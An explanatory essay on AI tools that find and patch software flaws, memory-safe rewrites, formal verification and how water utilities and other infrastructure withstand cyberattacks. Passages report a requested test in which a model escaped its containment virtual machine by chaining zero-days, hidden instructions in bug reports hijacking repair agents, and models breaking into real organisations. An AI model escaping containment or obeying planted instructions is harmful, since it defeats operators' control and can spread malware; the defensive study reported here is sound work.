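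This is a promising way to test patches, but Liu and colleagues do not say how many flaws they used, so the percentages may be imprecise. Both agents also ran on the same model and may have missed the same problems. Even at a 90% success rate, an application with ten flaws would have only a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of having them all repaired.

### Programmes that repair real software

Google's Big Sleep is an AI agent that searches for unknown software flaws. In 2025 Google Cloud reported that Big Sleep and Google's threat researchers had identified a critical flaw in SQLite that only attackers knew about and were about to use. This would be strong evidence for defensive AI, because most discoveries of flaws don't show whether anyone was planning an attack. But SecurityWeek's *Google Says AI Agent Thwarted Exploitation of Critical Vulnerability* reports that Google would not explain how it had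 foiled the attack.

Other discoveries are easier to check. Techzine's *Google's AI Big Sleep discovers twenty new security vulnerabilities in open source* reports that Big Sleep found flaws in software including FFmpeg and ImageMagick, which many other programs use to handle video and pictures. The company lists flaws on a public tracker once it has disclosed them, according to Google's *A summer of security*.

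CodeMender, a second Google agent, writes patches. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that in six months the tool had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects, some with up to 4.5 million lines of code. At that pace, repairing the 1,094 flaws from Anthropic's scan would take more than seven years. Google's *From finding to fixing* describes connecting CodeMender to OSS-Fuzz, a service that continuously tests open-source software, so that maintainers receive a suggested patch with each report. Google has since offered the tool to companies as a managed service, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Makes CodeMender Available as Managed AI Security Agent*. Google Cloud's *Protect codebases at machine speed* explains that AI judges check each fix, but developers still review and approve it.

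OpenAI's Patch the Planet relies more openly on human labour. Engineers from the security company Trail of Bits first ask a project's maintainers what help they want. The engineers then use OpenAI's models to look for flaws, reproduce each one, remove duplicates and write patches. *Patch the Planet* (2026) explains that the engineers review every finding before it reaches a maintainer because the models raise many false alarms. The maintainers decide which patches to accept.

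AI saved the engineers the most time when building testing tools. Trail of Bits used GPT-5.5-Cyber to build a set of fuzzing tests in less than a day, which the company estimates would normally take several weeks. Another tool analyses old CVEs and searches other programs for similar mistakes. A third technique gives the same input to different programs that follow the same standard, since a difference in their behaviour may reveal a bug.

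In the first week, the engineers submitted 64 proposed code changes and filed 51 reports across 19 projects, according to Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026). By early November, the running count in Trail of Bits' *From the maintainers* covered 72 codebases:

| Stage | Number | Share of reported flaws and other issues |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 2,055 | 100% |
| Patch written | 679 | 33% |
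| Patch accepted by the project | 472 | 23% |
| Still waiting for a patch | 1,376 | 67% |

Maintainers had accepted about 70% of the patches, and the other 207 were still open. The bigger backlog was therefore in writing patches, even with professional engineers and some of the strongest models. Maintainers praised the quality of the reports in comments that Trail of Bits selected for its own page. One said the engineers had found nine new vulnerabilities in four days, although the project had had a security audit the year before. Another was pleased with the findings but said it would "take us a while to get through them all".

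### Rewriting code in safer languages

Fixing flaws one by one doesn't stop programmers from making the same mistakes again. A memory-safe language prevents a large class of mistakes from becoming exploitable flaws. Suppose a program reserves space for ten numbers and receives eleven. In an older language such as C, the program may write the eleventh over whatever is stored next to the first ten, and an attacker who chooses that number carefully may be able to take control. A memory-safe language such as Rust blocks the write. Microsoft and Google's Chrome team have each traced about 70% of the flaws they studied to memory errors.

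Rewriting an old program takes years and produces nothing new to sell, so companies have rarely done it. AI could make rewrites more common by speeding them up. In 2026, developers used AI to port 535,496 lines of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, to a memory-safe language in 11 days.

Nobody can read code at that speed. A careful reviewer who checked 300 lines an hour would need about 1,800 hours, or roughly a year of full-time work, to read the port once. Developers can run the old program's tests on the new one, but the DARPA contest showed how much such tests can miss. A translation can also copy errors in the program's logic. Rust lets programmers switch off some of its protections in marked sections of code, so a hurried port that does this often would gain less safety.

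Rewriting all existing code may be unnecessary. Google reported in 2024 that memory errors had fallen from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24%, mainly because its programmers wrote new code in memory-safe languages. They left most of the old code alone, reasoning that memory errors become rarer as code ages and people repair them. AI weakens that reasoning somewhat, because it finds flaws that human reviewers missed for decades. OpenAI's models, for example, found a 23-year-old memory error in the operating system OpenBSD.

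Keeping the old language and adding automatic checks takes less work than rewriting the program. Google used CodeMender to add such checks to parts of libwebp, an image library with a memory error that attackers exploited in 2023. The checks stop the program before it writes outside the space it reserved. This prevents a takeover but can still interrupt a service, which matters if the program controls a pump.

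Memory safety also leaves many other flaws in place. Java is memory-safe, but 23 of the 63 planted flaws in DARPA's contest were in Java programs. Contestants had to deal with endless loops and programs that could be tricked into opening the wrong file or running an attacker's command.

### What a proof guarantees

Formal verification uses a mathematical proof to show that a program meets its specification. In principle, it can rule out every flaw that would violate the specification. Suppose a bank's program moves an amount *x* from an account holding *a* to one holding *b*, and the specification requires the total to stay the same. The new balances are *a* − *x* and *b* + *x*, which always add up to *a* + *b*. This proof covers every case, while a tester would have to try about 6 × 10⁵⁷ combinations of 64-bit values for *a*, *b* and *x* to be equally sure.

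Trying to write the proof can also expose a mistake. Suppose the program reads both balances before changing either, and a customer transfers 30 from an account holding 100 to the same account. The program writes 70 and then 130, so the account wrongly gains 30. The proof fails for this case, so the programmer has to handle it.

But the specification has a serious gap, because it allows *x* to be negative. If two customers have 100 each and one sends the other −50, the sender ends up with 150 and the other with 50. The total is still 200, so the program has met its specification even though the sender has stolen 50. Requiring *x* to be more than zero and no more than *a* closes this gap. Someone who has stolen a customer's password could still transfer money, because the specification doesn't cover who may ask for a transfer.

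The physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023) that AI could make such proofs much more common. Finding a proof can be very hard, but a short, simple program can check one. People could therefore let a powerful AI write both the code and the proof without trusting it or understanding how it works, because the checker would reject a false proof. Tegmark and Omohundro mainly wanted to control AI more capable than humans, and reasoned that even a superintelligence cannot do what is mathematically impossible. The same applies to an attacker's AI, which cannot exploit a flaw that the proof has ruled out.

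*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) sets out a broader scheme that needs a mathematical model of how a system affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks whether the system meets the specification within that model. For example, a controller might check a water tank every minute and stop the pump once the tank is 90% full. If the pump adds at most 5% a minute, the verifier can prove that the level will never pass 95%. But if the model assumes that the sensor always works and the sensor sticks at 60%, the tank will overflow even though the proof is valid.

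Some software is easier to specify well than others. For example, engineers can state precisely that one program must never read another's memory. Defining every safe state of a power grid during a storm would be much harder. AI could suggest a definition, but people would still have to decide whether it was the right one.

Proofs have worked for small, important programs. In 2009, researchers in Australia completed a proof that seL4, an operating system kernel of about 10,000 lines, matched its specification. In a later DARPA project, engineers used seL4 on an unmanned helicopter to separate its flight controls from less trusted software. DARPA hired attackers and gave them access to the less trusted software, but they could not reach the flight controls.

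Building and verifying seL4 cost roughly $400 a line. At that rate, the Linux kernel, with about 40 million lines, would cost $16 billion, and the cost of proofs tends to rise faster than the size of a program. AI could greatly reduce this cost, but the helicopter example suggests it would be cheaper to prove only that the barriers between programs work, so that a flaw in one program doesn't let an attacker reach the rest.

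### Old equipment, cost and attackers

None of these methods helps until the new software is running. In Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON*, an official at ARPA-H, the US health research agency that supported DARPA's contest, said that healthcare organisations take an average of 491 days to patch a flaw, compared with 60 to 90 days in other sectors. The contest's systems submitted patches in an average of 45 minutes. Even if writing the patch took two weeks of those 491 days, writing it in 45 minutes would still leave a delay of about 477 days.

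An essay on Schneier on Security suggests that AI could shorten the rest of the delay by testing each update on a simulated copy of the customer's systems. This would help only to the extent that the copy matched the real systems. Microsoft missed the bug behind its November 2026 outage because its test machines differed too much from its real servers, and an old pumping station may be much harder to copy than a server.

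For equipment that nobody can update, the essay proposes AI that inspects incoming traffic and blocks attacks. A small gateway with formally verified code could do part of this job for an old controller by letting through only a short list of commands. An attacker could still misuse a command on the list, so the operator would have to choose those commands carefully.

Human labour is likely to cost more than the AI. Patch the Planet gives each project a week of an engineer's time. Doing the same for the 1,000 or so projects in Anthropic's scan would take 20 engineers about a year. In the first months, most of the flaws they reported would probably still be unpatched. Any developer who then rewrote the programs would also have to review the new code.

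Attackers can use many of the same tools. DARPA arranged for all seven finalists to publish their systems, which search for flaws and produce inputs that trigger them. Such an input is usually not a working exploit, but it gives an attacker a good start on writing one. Tools for rewriting or verifying code are safer to share, since an attacker gains little from making someone else's program more secure.

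Companies also need to contain defensive agents securely. Trail of Bits asked GPT-5.6-Cyber to break out of the type of virtual machine that developers use to contain agents, and it escaped three times. The third time, it found three zero-days by itself and combined them. Companies therefore cannot assume that such a virtual machine will contain an agent, though the escapes are not evidence of misalignment, because the model was doing what the engineers asked.

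An intruder might also try to manipulate a repair agent, for instance by hiding instructions in code or a bug report that the agent reads. A reviewer might catch a malicious patch if the agent can only suggest changes. But if the agent can install patches on thousands of machines by itself, an intruder who controls it could use them to spread malware, as the NotPetya attackers did with M.E.Doc's updates. Requiring approval for each patch would reduce this danger but lose much of the speed of automated repair.

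According to the same essay, attackers are likely to turn more to deceiving people and stealing passwords if these tools do make software much harder to break into. The hackers who heated French supermarket refrigerators, for example, needed only default passwords.

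## Keeping essential services running when software fails

Better software and restricted AI models would reduce the number of successful attacks, but some attacks and faulty updates will still get through. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that societies should prepare for this much more than they do. Most proposals for managing advanced AI try to control which systems developers build and who can use them, but this gets harder as training becomes cheaper and more people can build a dangerous system. The paper therefore calls for more adaptation, which means reducing the harm an AI capability does once it is widely available. The equivalent in climate policy is building flood defences rather than cutting emissions.

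They describe harm from AI as a chain of events. Somebody uses an AI system in a dangerous way, this causes some initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. A society can intervene before each of these. For a water utility, the measures might look like this:

| Type of measure | What it aims to prevent | Examples at a water utility |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | The attempted attack | Prosecuting attackers; taking pump controllers off the internet |
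| Defence | Loss of control over the pumps | Strong passwords; AI that finds and patches flaws |
| Remedy | Customers going without safe water | A full water tower; staff who can run the pumps by hand; working backups |

Bernardi and colleagues mention backup power for hospitals and drills for restarting a power grid as illustrations, but do not say which measures work best. A wave of attacks on American water systems in July 2026 provides some evidence on that question.

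### What kept the water running

In July, CISA saw attackers target more than 100 internet-exposed water systems in at least 12 states, according to SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms*. Mondaq's *Rising Cyberattacks On U.S. Water Infrastructure* explains that the attackers reached controllers over the internet and changed the devices' addresses and passwords. Operators could then no longer monitor or control their equipment.

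WaterWorld's *Cyberattacks targeting U.S. water systems prompt renewed focus on utility cybersecurity* reports that more than 30 of the systems were in Minnesota, where most utilities kept running by switching to manual operation. In Braham, the attack shut down the well and treatment plant. ASIS International's *OT Experts Call For More Controls* describes what seems to be the same plant, where staff isolated the affected system, restored a backup and restarted the plant in 90 minutes. Residents never lost water, because the tower usually holds enough for two days.

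Recovery can also take much longer without customers noticing. In March 2026, ransomware disabled the control system at the water plant in Minot, North Dakota, which serves about 80,000 people. According to National Law Review's *Water Treatment Facility Downed with Ransomware Attack*, operators read gauges by hand for 16 hours and the supply was unaffected, but the city took more than two weeks to set up a new server.

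Manual operation cannot undo damage done before staff take over. The FBI reported flooding and loss of pressure in the July attacks. Low pressure can let untreated groundwater seep into pipes, and some utilities told customers to boil their water (Lyngaas, 2026, *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states has officials on edge*). Staff also have to know that something is wrong before they can take over. Mondaq describes related attacks in which intruders altered the readings on operators' screens and disabled alarms. A gauge that doesn't depend on the control system would still show the true level, which supports Dubber and Lazar's call for analogue backups.

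The July attacks were a fairly easy test, because locking operators out of a controller is less harmful than destroying a pump. They show that small utilities can cope with a short loss of automation, but not whether those utilities could cope for months.

### Disconnecting for longer

A remote attacker cannot send commands to a controller with no outside connection, but operators sometimes don't know which equipment is connected. TechRadar's *We need to stop confusing compliance with security* reports that on 17 November, nearly four months after the attacks, the security firm Securin could still reach 791 controllers of a single model online. Seven in ten exposed units of that model used mobile networks, often through modems installed by contractors, who sometimes didn't document them.

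Some governments want operators to prepare for long periods of isolation. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *CI Fortify* (2025) encourages operators to be able to disconnect vital control systems for three months while maintaining critical services, and to rebuild those systems quickly. The US agency CISA has a programme of the same name, which asks operators to plan to work without reliable phones, internet access or outside suppliers, according to TechInformed's *CISA tells critical infrastructure operators to plan for isolation*. Cybersecurity Dive reports that CISA has begun assessing how well some operators could do this, and that it wants equipment makers to remove obstacles. Software that must check its licence with its maker, for example, might stop working when an operator disconnects it.

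Staffing may be a bigger obstacle. In July, the city of Plymouth, Minnesota, found compromised controllers at two water towers and 14 sewer pumping stations. If someone had to visit each of these 16 sites every four hours, and each visit took half an hour including the drive, there would be eight hours of work every four hours, so two people would have to be on duty at all times. Over a 168-hour week, that takes between eight and nine full-time staff, before allowing for holidays or illness. Existing employees could cover this with overtime for a weekend, but hardly for three months.

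The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) tries to measure a society's resilience to advanced AI by first identifying what should help the society withstand a shock, then designing a way to measure it. For a utility, a useful measure would be how many days its current staff could run it by hand. A tabletop exercise can test who would make which decisions, but only a drill with the automation switched off would show whether staff can still work the valves.

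### Backups, safe limits and a second supplier

A backup connected to the main network may not survive an attack on that network. In November 2026, five US agencies advised operators of industrial refrigeration to keep tested backups offline, according to Help Net Security's *US agencies warn attackers are targeting refrigeration systems that protect food* (2026). Testing can reveal that a backup is incomplete or needs a server that nobody has ready. Staff have to close the attacker's way in before restoring a backup, or the attacker can return.

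The agencies also recommended limits on the settings that equipment will accept. If a freezer will not accept a setting above a safe temperature from its controller, an intruder who takes over the controller can do less damage, provided they cannot also change the limit. Such limits also protect against staff mistakes and faulty software.

Using more than one supplier reduces the chance that everything fails together. Suppose a utility has four pumps and needs two of them to meet ordinary demand. If all four use the same make of controller, and that make has a 1% chance of failing in a given year, there is a 1% chance that all the pumps stop. If two pumps use another make with the same risk, the chance of losing all four falls to 0.01%, assuming the makes fail independently. The chance of losing at least two rises to about 2%, but the other two can still meet ordinary demand. However, the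 utility has to buy spare parts and train staff for both makes, and the benefit shrinks if both contain the same software.

Neighbouring utilities could get some of this protection more cheaply by each choosing a different supplier. Each utility would need to learn only one system, and if a fault disabled one town's equipment, the next town could still help.

### Sending an update to a few machines first

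Software companies can limit the damage from a faulty update by releasing it in stages and stopping if machines begin to fail. They can also have each machine keep the previous version and return to it automatically if the new one doesn't start. The machine has to do this itself because a crashed computer may be unable to receive instructions, as CrowdStrike's customers found.

Suppose a company has 100,000 machines to update, and a faulty update stops every machine that loads it. Technicians can repair 500 machines a day. In a staged release, the company sends the update to 1% of machines first and waits a day, which is long enough to notice the fault and halt the release. Automatic reversal, where available, restores 95% of the stopped machines.

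| Release | Machines to repair without reversal | Machines to repair with reversal |
|---|---|---|
| To all machines at once | 100,000 (200 days) | 5,000 (10 days) |
| To 1% first | 1,000 (2 days) | 50 (less than a day) |

Delaying an update is risky if it fixes a flaw that attackers are using. For an operator with 100,000 machines, if one update in 1,000 is faulty and stops every machine that installs it, sending each update to all machines at once stops an average of 100 machines per update, assuming faulty updates aren't reversed. Sending it to 1% of the machines first, and waiting a day to catch faults before updating the rest, stops an average of one, or 99 fewer. But if attackers break into 0.1% of the 99,000 waiting machines that day, that is also 99 machines. Under these assumptions, and if a crash does as much harm as a break-in, waiting a day is worthwhile only when an unpatched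 machine has less than a 0.1% chance of being broken into that day.

Staging keeps a faulty update from stopping all 100,000 machines at once, an advantage the averages don't show. Break-ins spread over many days would be easier to handle than a simultaneous outage, although an attacker could choose to strike everywhere at once.

A staged release can also miss faults. If a fault affects only one machine in 1,000, there is a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) that none of the first 1,000 machines will show it. Other faults appear only under unusual conditions. The fault behind Microsoft's outage in November 2026 was of this kind, and it had passed through a gradual release. The first group should therefore include many kinds of machine, preferably ones whose owners have a spare, rather than a small hospital's only server.

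### Why many operators are unprepared

These measures are mostly old advice, but audits suggest that many utilities haven't followed even simpler instructions. Hammer's *The Password Was Still the Factory Default* cites a May 2024 report by the US Environmental Protection Agency, which found that more than 70% of the water systems it had checked in the previous eight months or so broke basic federal cybersecurity rules. Some had never changed default passwords, and others hadn't removed former employees' access. According to Axios' *Cyberattacks expose U.S. water vulnerabilities* (2026), utilities are short of staff and money, and also have to deal with ageing pipes and climate change.

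Remote control is attractive because it saves labour. Hammer writes that it can let two people run a plant that used to need six. If a utility rehired the other four at $80,000 each, it would pay $320,000 a year. That is $6.40 per household if 50,000 households share the cost, and $640 if only 500 do. Small towns could share a trained crew, which would work well unless attackers hit all the towns on the same day.

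James Winebrenner, who runs the network security company Elisity, told CSO Online, in an article reposted on longform.social, that CISA's programme "gets the doctrine right" but that operators aren't making the investment it needs to work. His company would profit from such investment, but the figures for small towns support his claim.

Private operators also have less reason to prepare than society does, because much of the harm falls on other people. In the NotPetya attack, customers of the companies directly hit lost about four times as much as those companies reported losing. A company that considered only its own losses would therefore have counted about a fifth of the combined damage, and might reject a precaution whose total benefit to everyone was well above its cost. A town-owned water utility has no shareholders, but the town council may still prefer low bills to a precaution whose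 benefits nobody sees in most years.

Regulation could correct this, and at least some of the industry accepts it. The American Water Works Association supports nationwide minimum requirements, though AWWA (2026) says a single set of rules is unlikely to suit utilities of very different sizes. Rules would not help a town that cannot afford to comply unless they came with funding. Compensation after an attack, which Bernardi and colleagues suggest, would spread the losses more fairly, but it could weaken the incentive to prepare unless operators had to meet basic standards to qualify.

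### Who coordinates an emergency

CISA is the main American agency for helping infrastructure operators. About 1,000 people, nearly a third of its workforce, left in the first months of President Trump's second term, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left*. The White House says CISA has since added more than 200 people in important roles and expects more than 400 others. That would replace about 600 of the 1,000, though new staff will take time to gain the experience of those who left. *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* (Greig, 2026) reports that Democrats in Congress asked a government watchdog in August to examine the effects, because little is known about how the agency has replaced the lost knowledge.

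The administration's 2027 budget request would cut jobs at CISA despite the hiring drive. According to MeriTalk's *CISA Budget Request Targets Partnerships, Cuts Nearly 900 Jobs*, it would remove 867 positions, including 120 of the 145 in the division that leads voluntary partnerships with industry and other countries. MeriTalk reports a total reduction of $386 million, while Mother Jones reports $700 million. Congress has not yet decided on the request.

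CISA can order civilian federal agencies to patch or disconnect their systems, but it mostly has to persuade private companies and local utilities. If the president declares a grid security emergency, however, the energy secretary can order power grid operators to take protective measures. Wider powers of this kind might help when one operator's infected network threatens others and the operator is reluctant to lose business by shutting it down. They would also be risky, because an official may not know which services depend on that network. Ordering every utility to disconnect at once could itself cause a widespread failure if the utilities had not practised working by hand.

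Governments and AI developers also need a way to warn operators quickly. A US executive order of June 2026 told the Treasury to lead a clearinghouse that coordinates the search for software flaws and decides which to fix first, according to Small Wars Journal's *The Gathering AI Storm and Challenge to Stability* (2026). This could prevent attacks, but operators need a faster warning when an attack is already under way. When Anthropic found that its models had broken into real organisations, the two it had managed to reach had not noticed. If a utility doesn't notice a break-in, the developer may have to raise the alarm, so it needs to know whom to call at any hour.

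George Franco, a retired US Army officer who wrote the Small Wars Journal essay, also wants stronger civil defence. The United States usually handles a disaster by sending crews and supplies from unaffected regions, but an AI-enabled attack could hit many regions at once and leave little help to send. Franco proposes local stocks of food, water, fuel and medicine, training for volunteers, and hospitals that can treat mass casualties with impaired computer systems. He says Sweden and Taiwan have prepared more thoroughly. He also suggests that essential services copy the American military's practice of having three fallbacks for important communications, some of which need no internet. Most of these preparations would also help in a storm or an ordinary power cut, which makes their cost easier to justify.

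Household generators and batteries, which he also recommends, would mainly help people who can afford them. Shared supplies would reach more people, but they would have to be large. At four litres of drinking water per person per day, a city the size of Minot would need 320,000 litres a day, or about 11 full 30,000-litre tankers. It could probably borrow the tankers from its neighbours. If 100 such cities lost their water on the same day, they would need more than 1,000 tanker loads daily, and many of their neighbours would be short of water themselves.
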